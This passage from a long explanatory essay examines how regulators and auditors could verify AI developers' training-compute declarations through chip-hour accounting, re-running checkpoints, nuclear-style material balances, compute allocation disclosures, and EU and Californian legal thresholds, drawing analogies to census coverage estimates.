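If 10% of the intervals are false, re-running a sample of 30 gives a 96% chance of detection. If only 1% are false, the verifier needs about 300 for a similar chance. For a given false share, the sample size needed does not depend on the length of the run. Thirty intervals are 3% of a run with 1,000 checkpoints but only 0.3% of a run with 10,000, so checking the largest runs takes relatively little extra compute, provided that a substantial share of the run is false.

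The match can only be approximate because chips may give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. Baker and colleagues say that developers can remove most of this variation from inference with little overhead, and they cite training experiments in which the variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

A successful match shows that the declared work leads to the claimed result. The developer might still not have done that work, since there might be a way to produce a plausible history with less computation. The verifier would therefore need further tests, such as confirming that the initial parameters and the order of the data were random, or checking that each checkpoint performs better on the data it has just seen than on other data. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests. A random data order is also impossible when the model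 generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

The sum also needs the amount of computing each job took. Suppose the hypothetical developer ran 20 million chip-hours of experiments but declares 28 million. The residual drops from 8.2 million to 0.2 million and the account appears to balance, although the true use of 8 million chip-hours is still unknown. Every experiment on the list could be genuine and pass the re-running test. Such padding would make the balance worthless, because a developer could hide any undeclared use in the excess.

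A legal threshold gives a developer a reason to understate a training run, and having to account for all its computing then gives it a reason to overstate its other work. Baker and colleagues would look for work declared more than once and for computations that the declared result does not need, and they consider the second task harder. The verifier also has to relate chip-hours to operations, through formulas or sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines one such method, checking the declared work against the electric current a chip draws.

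Re-running helps keep false entries out of the sum, and the sum limits how much computing a developer could have used to fabricate a history.

### The precedent in nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors also use a balancing equation, but they have to consider that a country might be lying about its plutonium, whereas demographers rarely have to suspect a whole country of lying about its births. Baker and colleagues developed their division of the task from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

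The central quantity is material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The first three terms give the amount the plant should hold according to its books, and the last is the amount measured there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should then hold 600 kg. If the measured inventory is 560 kg, MUF is 40 kg.

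Some of that may be measurement error, since a large plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, and some sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, σ. If no plutonium is missing, MUF should vary around zero and exceed 1.65σ only 5% of the time, so 1.65σ is a possible alarm threshold. If the errors come to 1% of the year's receipts, σ is 80 kg and the threshold is about 130 kg, so a MUF of 40 kg is unremarkable.

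Under the same test, a loss must reach about 3.3σ, or 260 kg, to have a 95% chance of being detected. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a one-percent error at a plant of this size can conceal more than thirty times that amount. A small percentage error in a large developer's chip-hours can likewise conceal a training run above the EU threshold.

If the same plant calculated a balance every month, each balance would cover about 670 kg of receipts, σ would be about 6.7 kg, and the alarm threshold would fall to 11 kg. But, as with Epoch AI's price estimates, this improvement is reliable only if the errors differ from one period to the next. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which can give evidence of tampering even if the plutonium was measured poorly.

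The operator supplies the initial figures for all four terms in the equation, so an operator that had diverted plutonium could report a false closing inventory that brought MUF to zero. Inspectors therefore visit when the operator takes its inventory, measure a random sample of the material themselves, and compare their results with the operator's. Without this independent measurement, a small MUF would show only that the operator's books were consistent.

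Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder. Like sealed fuel assemblies, they are separate items with serial numbers, so the expected discrepancy is exactly zero. If the register lists 50,000 chips and an inspector finds 49,990, the inspector can ask about the ten specific chips that are missing.

Chip-hours are harder to account for than plutonium. Plutonium that has not left a plant is still there for an inspector to measure at the end of the year, but a chip-hour is gone once it has passed. An inspector can establish how many chip-hours were available in a quarter by counting the chips at its beginning and end, but cannot go back and measure how the developer used them. To find that out, the inspector has to rely on records, on sensors that were already running at the time, or on re-running the work.

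A residual would then be a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could first ask for clarification and, if the answers were unsatisfactory, investigate particular sites, demand more intrusive checks or require a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. In nuclear inspections, a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

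In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a version of compute accounting that AI companies could start on their own, using reports it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. Their immediate purpose is "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. The AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requirements for how American companies allocate their computing, and the disclosures would let others check whether a company met such requirements.

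Lifland divides the auditor's work into two parts, much as Baker and colleagues do. The auditor has to confirm that the computing it can examine follows the claimed allocation, and that the company is using no other computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the details.

Each company would keep a database covering all its computing, with an entry for each piece of work. Every entry would give the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time at which the work ran. One of their illustrative entries is a research job that took 96,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for four days. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

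| Work | User on record | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; other jobs and agents that it started |
| Inference for customers | Customer's login or access key | Model; amount of text; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference for staff | Access key | Model; amount of text; transcript; research jobs that it launched |
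| Monitoring for misuse and other problems | Owner of the job | Model; amount of text; transcript; the work under observation |

The database would leave out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them. The links between jobs would let an auditor trace work back to the person or agent that began it, which matters because AI agents now start much of the work themselves.

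The company would next convert the hours on different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It would also estimate its idle time, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment that staff have not yet switched on. With a mixture of AI and human judgement, it would then separate work that makes AI more capable from work that does not. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company under no limit and the other for a company that has moved computing away from capabilities research:

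| Use | No limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish a summary of this kind, perhaps every two weeks, along with an account of the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as having no effect on capabilities. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to its size, as when financial auditors sample transactions by value. The formula for sampling checkpoints applies too, so a project that used 10% of the computing in this class would have about a 96% chance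 of appearing in the sample.

An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure, ideally with government support, according to Lifland. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports through a channel that penalises false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and later move to financial filings or direct regulation. They expect executives who could be liable for errors to check the figures more carefully themselves.

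Dean and Larsen concede that the baseline audit, with logging, classification and disclosure as described above, is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the audit's error within about 6% even under that pressure, but this figure is a projection for a system that no one has yet tried. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the project's blog, they wrote that they had published quickly and were not very confident in any particular detail. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips had a similar error, about 7%, but Epoch could compare its estimate with totals from Nvidia.

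Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the claim being tested. If it means 6% of all the company's chip-hours, an auditor could easily tell the two invented companies apart, since they devote 66% and 20% of their computing to capabilities. The paper also discusses a cap of 15%, and an error of six percentage points would make it hard to tell a company that kept to that cap from one that used 20%.

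The amount of training compute this audit could miss depends on the size of the developer. For the developer with 45,000 H100s, six percent of chip-hours would be enough for about 8 × 10^24 operations in a quarter, slightly below the EU threshold. For a developer with 500,000, it would be enough for 9 × 10^25, or nine times the threshold. Even this audit would therefore miss some runs that European law treats as significant, although it would put a much lower limit on their size than an outside count could.

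The public summary would not give the training compute of any one model, because capabilities research includes experiments and other work as well as final training runs. An auditor with access to the database could estimate it more closely by adding up the entries that contributed to that model, if the links between jobs were complete.

Defining the categories is a problem here, as it was in the census, where different definitions of race produced a large part of one apparent undercount. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that experts would apply in much the same way and that would hold up if companies redescribed their work to suit it. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would give companies no credit for spending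 computing on safety research or on customers. In doubtful cases, though, they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than the reverse.

A balancing equation doesn't help an auditor decide what a chip-hour was used for, because the total stays the same if a company moves an hour from one category to another. Compute accounting can show that hours are missing, but the auditor has to read the code, the project descriptions or the transcripts to classify the rest.

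### The costs

That reading exposes the most valuable things an AI company owns. In the system Baker and colleagues describe, declarations would include the model's parameters, the training code, and the data from both training and use. They propose that the verifier examine this material in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The verifier would supply and guard the chips so it could trust the results. The developer would control everything that left the building and might release only a pass-or-fail verdict. Scher and Thiergart, who have rival governments in mind, call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

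The commercial version has its own privacy problems. Its database would contain customers' conversations and a record of what each researcher was working on, and an outside auditor would need access to at least some of this.

Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping accounting errors small might require a sensor or a network monitor for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. One device per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the devices. They borrow a solution from the IAEA, whose inspectors read their instruments on site while the plant's owner supervises. The owner of a data centre could also take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

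Much of this equipment does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined opponent. Many AI chips already have security features that could help a verifier, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are strong enough. They cite, for example, the 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools unready in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. An international agreement to pause training would therefore probably have to begin by shutting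 data centres down, and the tools would later allow them to reopen.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a company that falsified its accounts might need many people to stay silent. Baker and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken as AI systems take over more of the work.

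Compute accounting would also give the verifier considerable power. An organisation that could examine every large use of AI would hold a lot of sensitive information. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power, and their proposals exclude small-scale computing partly for this reason. The danger is greatest with chips that cannot run without regular permission from the verifier, since whoever grants permission could stop a rival's work. One remedy would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Another would be to let the developer license its own chips while the verifier watched, so the verifier would know which chips were running but could not turn them off.

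## The case for relying on self-reports, and the case against measuring training compute

Both kinds of ledger exist because outsiders doubt the developer's own figure, but European and Californian law start from it. The developer calculates its training compute by a published rule, and regulators can penalize it for ignoring the duties that follow from the result. This approach takes far less work than counting chips or auditing job logs, and it is already in force.

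The main argument for relying on self-reports is that developers have the best records. Outside estimates of a model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, as Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, while European rules expect developers to get within 30%. Another argument is about timing. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policy, while those who act too late may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They favour making companies disclose how they manage risk and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The disclosures would then supply evidence for later laws.

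### What the European rules count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to estimate training compute. If a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, the Commission will normally treat it as general-purpose, and its developer must keep technical documentation. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

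For the higher threshold, the general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. The annex applies it as follows:

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Computing that directly changes the model's parameters, including later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
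| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them | No |
| Training the larger model in distillation, where a small model learns from a large one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers | No |

Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, training compute includes the computing used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten.

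The Commission counts later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so the total keeps growing after release and a model can cross the threshold months after it reaches the market. The developer must also make its first estimate before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, with the number of operations to two significant figures and an explanation of how it reached that number. The first figure a regulator receives may therefore be a forecast, unlike a census form, which describes a household on a date that has already arrived.

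### Two ways to calculate the same figure

The annex offers two formulas, and developers may also use other methods. The hardware-based formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

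The architecture-based formula ignores the chips and works from the model and its data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for processing the token, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

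The two formulas draw on different records, so one can be used to check the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two approaches as one possible way to verify a declared figure. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, the hardware formula gave about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the model has 390 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the architecture formula gives the same total.

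Now suppose the developer reports only 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. With the same chip-hours, its utilisation would have been about 10%, implausibly low for a large run. To make the report believable, the developer would also have to hide roughly three-quarters of the chip-hours and misstate the number of parameters or tokens. It could do this if every input came from its own staff. The comparison is more like the demographers' check when the cloud company supplies the chip-hours, and Erben and colleagues note that such companies may be able to verify usage without seeing a customer's proprietary information.

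The two results can also differ for innocent reasons. The factor of six applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model uses an eighth of them, an analyst who puts the full number into the formula would overstate the total about eightfold. The hardware estimate also depends on the number format. The annex counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one. A verifier who knows the chip-hours but not the format could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

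### What the 30% tolerance allows

The annex accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. The margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training has finished. The developer should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

If a developer reports R operations, the true figure can thus lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. A model reported at either 7.7 × 10^24 or 1.43 × 10^25 could really be at the 10^25 threshold. An honest report between those two figures may not establish which side of the threshold the model is on. For reports outside that range, an error within the tolerance does not change the legal result.

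Demographers would express the same tolerance differently, because they calculate net coverage error as a percentage of the independent estimate. If the true figure is 1.3 times the report, the report is 23% too low by their formula. If the true figure is 0.7 times the report, the report is 43% too high. A regulator comparing a report with a ledger would need to state which of the two it was using as the base. Otherwise, a developer that met the rule could appear to have broken it.

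Regulators might also have to detect smaller amounts of computing. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. When the original figure is unknown and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. About 1,100 H100s can perform that much computation in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

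### What a regulator can demand today

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, evaluate their models, order changes or a recall, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could request the calculation behind a compute figure, which developers should already have documented. It can also classify a model as carrying systemic risk if the developer failed to report it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

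A finding about compute would not fully settle how a model should be classified. Developers of models above 10^25 may argue that their model is not among the most advanced, although they bear the burden of proof, and the Commission may classify a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact warrant it. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

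It is unclear whether a regulator has ever recalculated a developer's figure. The European guidelines predate the enforcement powers, and California's official account of its definitions doesn't mention such a check. The Commission must also keep the evidence from its investigations confidential, so outsiders might not hear about a recalculation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic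 risks.

The two laws can give different totals for the same model. Suppose training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and the developer spends another 3 × 10^25 generating private synthetic data. Under the European rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The Californian definition does not mention synthetic data, so on a narrow reading the total stays at 8 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model.

SB 53 relies heavily on companies to describe their own practices. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, and legislators had removed an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the H100s for a run of 10^26 operations would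 cost about $140 million, so one fine would be less than 1% of that cost. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety, but a false compute figure might not by itself qualify.

### Verification in California

Californian lawmakers have since moved towards outside checks. In August 2026 the legislature passed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would make independent verification mandatory.

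Two bills followed on 7 December, and neither is law. AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports both bills. SB 27 would make large developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. It would also require independent verification of the reports and cap the computing used to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These reports would be close to the compute allocation disclosures that the AI Futures Project had proposed a month earlier.

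Some of this may happen voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

A certified verifier's evidence might still not be independent. According to Stan, METR, an AI evaluation group, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. It also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved. A verifier that relied only on a developer's own logs for a compute figure would have a similar problem.

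The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The factors it must consider include how simple the test is, how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, and whether people outside the company can verify that a model or developer falls within the definitions. These aims can conflict. A definition based on everything that improves a model would be harder to avoid, but an outsider would need more kinds of records to check it.

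### Training compute as the wrong quantity

Other critics doubt that training compute identifies the models that matter, whoever reports it. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

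If that is right, California's threshold does not cover some of the models that have advanced the field. But Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. If they did, Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53. McCandlish also gave no total for any single model, and a ceiling based on Anthropic's chips could not show that the claim is too low.

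According to backslashN, the statement was bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, a secret project can reach that level with fewer chips. Nesov replied that this depends on the level at which abilities become dangerous. Nesov guessed that one of Anthropic's largest models had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods had made training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match that model, which would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. That many chips would be hard to hide, but the number needed would keep falling as methods improved.

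On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations because leading models use about a hundred times more, roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that rules written for the most advanced AI would then burden smaller companies, while their wealthier rivals could easily absorb the expense.

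Both positions can be true, since some leading models may take 10^27 operations to train while others that are nearly as capable take less than 10^26. But this makes it difficult to choose a good threshold, because one low enough to include the efficient models would also include less capable models from smaller developers.

Three features of current AI development weaken the connection between training compute and ability.

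A developer may use a lot of compute on experiments to find a better training method, then apply it in a final run that needs little. The European rules don't count those experiments if they help only through what the staff learn. This is sensible for describing one model, since a discovery can benefit many later models, but it means that a low figure may leave out research that used a lot of compute.

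Distillation has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The model then generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text, which takes another 4 × 10^24 at two operations per parameter per token. Training a small model of 50 billion parameters on this text takes 6 × 10^23. The European total for the small model is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, although it learned from a model whose training took eighteen times the threshold.

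Almost nine-tenths of that total is inference by the large model. An auditor who added up only the jobs labelled "training" would find 6 × 10^23 operations, about an eighth of the correct figure. So the chip-hour account would have to record what happened to the output of inference, as Dean and Larsen's proposed database would.

Many models produce better answers after release when they use extra computing to work through a problem at length, and this computing at inference does not count as training. Erben and colleagues discuss it along with synthetic data and "self-play", in which a model learns by competing against itself, and conclude that the correlation between the computing used in the main training run and a model's abilities has weakened. Frequent updates add to the difficulty because it is often unclear when a revised model has become a new one.

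### Replies to the objections

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Erben and colleagues do not recommend using a threshold to track a fixed level of ability over time, because better algorithms will steadily reduce the compute needed to reach that level. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators could then examine more closely, and would review the threshold regularly. They favor compute because developers can estimate it before training and know it before release, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can also verify it, at least in principle.

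This use still requires the most advanced models to be among those with the most training compute. McCandlish's statement casts some doubt on that, but we cannot tell whether it is true without compute totals for rival models.

The cost of computing partly addresses Sacks's worry about small companies. At the same assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million for the chips alone. That excludes hobbyists and most university groups, but a well-funded start-up could afford it. A revenue test can protect such companies, as SB 53's $500 million threshold does for its heavier duties. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the combination of compute and revenue thresholds for keeping the law's scope clear, but accepts that the definition of a frontier model could improve. Lawmakers who adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations could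 keep the revenue test.

The alternatives have their own weaknesses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In a response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer values loss as a research tool but warns that it is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things (Kaplan, 2026). Both legal definitions of training compute include reinforcement learning, so compute is the broader measure in this respect.

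Ritchie, who writes for the data publisher Our World in Data, gives a different reason to want the figure. Progress in AI comes from more computing and from better methods. If it comes mainly from computing, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power lines will limit its speed, but if it comes mainly from better methods, it could be much faster. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without knowing the training compute, so the figure would be valuable even if it predicted a model's abilities poorly. For example, other people need Anthropic's figures to test McCandlish's explanation of Claude's progress.

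Outside researchers rarely have such figures at present. Ritchie reports that they have no estimate for half of the models in Our World in Data's chart, mostly leading ones. The companies already know the numbers because they need them for regulatory reporting, and Ritchie argues that they could publish them the same day. A reader, Kevin Lacker, objected that companies count operations in different ways, so their figures would not be comparable. The European annex partly solves this, since a company could publish its total by the annex's rule and list what it had included.

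The objection to training compute is also weaker against a ledger of chip-hours than against a threshold, because a company-wide ledger covers experiments, inference and the training of large models for distillation, which the legal definitions partly leave out. If regulators limit a company's total research computing, as SB 27 would, they will not need to assign every chip-hour to a particular model, but they will still need to know the total number of chip-hours.

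### How accurate a check must be

A regulator that enforces a threshold needs only to know which side of it a model is on. The accuracy this requires depends on how far the model is from the line. Suppose an estimate may be too high or too low by a factor of k. It settles the question if

estimate / threshold > k, or estimate / threshold < 1/k

An estimate of 10^27 with a possible error of a factor of 30 means that the true figure is at least 3 × 10^25. That is enough to show that the model exceeds the European threshold, but not the Californian one. The table gives the distances for several totals:

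| Training compute | Distance from 10^25 | Distance from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 5 times below | 50 times below |
| 8 × 10^24 | 1.25 times below | 12.5 times below |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 times above | 3.3 times below |
| 9 × 10^25 | 9 times above | 1.1 times below |
| 3 × 10^26 | 30 times above | 3 times above |
| 10^27 | 100 times above | 10 times above |

A check that is accurate to within a factor of two would classify most of these models correctly. It would fail for the model at 8 × 10^24 under European law and the one at 9 × 10^25 under Californian law. Even the annex's 30% tolerance is too wide for those two.

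The choice of threshold therefore affects how hard the law is to verify. If many of Anthropic's models are somewhat below 10^26, small errors in estimating their compute could put them on the wrong side of California's present threshold. Most of them would be clearly above a threshold of 10^25, unless "considerably less" means a tenth as much, so outsiders could classify them with rougher evidence. The difficult cases would then be the models of smaller developers, which are more likely to be near 10^25. Sacks worries about the burdens on these developers.

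A chip count could spare some of those developers a detailed audit. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed for 90 days performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. A company with 500 of them could not reach 10^25 operations in that time, so a reliable record of its chips would be enough to clear it for that period.

For larger developers, the same ledger can be adequate for one law but useless for the other. The hypothetical company with an average of 45,000 H100s could have had up to about 20 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for an undeclared run of up to 2.9 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. If the declared uses are genuine, the ledger rules out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, which would take 69 million chip-hours, but not one of 10^25.

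Some false reports also have no legal effect. If that company reported 2 × 10^25 operations for a final run that took 4.3 × 10^25, both figures would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A regulator concerned only with thresholds could ignore the difference, but it would be a serious error for Ritchie's purpose, because researchers would underestimate the role of computing by more than half.

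Thresholds also apply to individual models, but chip records cover a whole company. The same 4.3 × 10^25 operations could have trained one model well above the European threshold or five models at 8.6 × 10^24 each, all below it. Both cases would use the same number of chip-hours, so the regulator could not distinguish them even with a perfect total. It would need job records that link the work to each model.

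## Chips that move without a record

A manufacturer's accounts record the first sale of a chip, but no public register records where it goes next. It may pass from a server maker to a distributor, then to a reseller and a data centre, perhaps in four different countries. Demographers have the same trouble with people who cross borders. Migration accounted for half of the range between the low and high population estimates for 2020. In the check for 2000, an error in the migration estimate had reversed the overall result.

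### The 2000 census

The 2000 census counted 281.4 million people. The Census Bureau's first demographic estimate was 279.6 million, so the census seemed to have counted 1.8 million too many. But the follow-up survey of households put the population at about 284.7 million, which would mean the census had missed 3.3 million.

The Bureau had to decide whether to correct the census with the survey's results before states used the figures to redraw electoral districts. The two checks gave population estimates five million apart and nobody could explain why, so in March 2001 Bureau officials recommended using the uncorrected count.

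The demographers doubted their figure for unauthorised immigration, for which they had no direct records. When they doubled the number they had assumed for the 1990s, their population estimate rose to 282.3 million. By October they had studied newer survey data on the foreign-born population and settled on 281.8 million. Other staff then found that the follow-up survey had missed millions of duplicate or otherwise mistaken census records, and the survey's final estimate was below the census count.

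| Estimate | Population (millions) | Net coverage error |
|---|---|---|
| First demographic estimate, early 2001 | 279.6 | +0.65% |
| First survey estimate, March 2001 | 284.7 | −1.2% |
| Demographic estimate with doubled assumption | 282.3 | −0.3% |
| Revised demographic estimate, October 2001 | 281.8 | −0.1% |
| Final survey estimate, March 2003 | 280.1 | +0.5% |

The episode damaged confidence in the demographic estimate as a measure of the total. One assumption had moved the estimate by 2.7 million people, enough to turn an apparent overcount into an undercount. For 2010 the Bureau published five series, ranging from 305.7 million to 312.7 million, which showed users how much the estimate depended on the assumptions.

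The first estimate was still useful, even though it was wrong. It was 2.2 million below the revised figure, while the survey's first estimate was 4.6 million above its final one. If the two had not disagreed, the Bureau might have used the survey's estimate, which had the larger error, to correct the count.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Demographers estimate the number of unauthorised immigrants by subtraction, which they call the residual method:

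unauthorised residents = foreign-born people observed − foreign-born people legally recorded

The observed number comes from a census or large survey. Researchers calculate the recorded number by adding up legal admissions and subtracting estimated deaths and departures. Robert Warren and Jeffrey Passel applied the method to the 1980 census and found that it included about 2.1 million unauthorised immigrants.

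That figure covered only the people the census counted, so researchers usually add an allowance for those it missed. They also have to assume that people report their birthplace truthfully and that the estimate of departures is about right. Small errors matter here for the same reason they do in the chip-hour residual. Suppose a survey finds 40 million foreign-born residents and the records account for 30 million. If the survey missed 3% of the foreign-born, the true difference is about 11.2 million instead of 10 million.

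For chips in China, the same calculation would start with the total number of AI chips in the country and subtract legal imports and domestic production. That total is hard to establish because nobody outside the country can survey its data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Subtracting a good record of legal chips from an incomplete count could even give a negative number.

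Growth-balance methods deal with a different gap, the deaths that a country fails to register. William Brass proposed an early version in the 1970s, and in 1987 Kenneth Hill extended it to use two censuses. The number of people above a given age rises as younger people reach that age and falls as people die:

growth rate = rate of entry − death rate

Two censuses supply the growth rate and the rate of entry, and the difference between them is the death rate that the censuses imply. Demographers compare it with the registered death rate for several age groups. In this invented example, all the figures are percentages per year:

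| Age group | Registered death rate | Death rate implied by the censuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and over | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 40 and over | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 and over | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Across the rows, implied deaths rise by 1.25 points for each additional point of registered deaths, so officials are registering about 1/1.25, or 80%, of deaths, even though registration looks complete from the middle row alone. The implied rates are also all half a point lower than 80% registration would produce, because the second census was more complete than the first and made the population appear to grow too fast.

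The calculation works only if officials register the same share of deaths at every adult age and the change in census coverage is also the same at every age. People must report their ages accurately, and migration must be small or known. Even then, the answer is relative to the censuses, so the table would not show it if both censuses missed the same tenth of the population.

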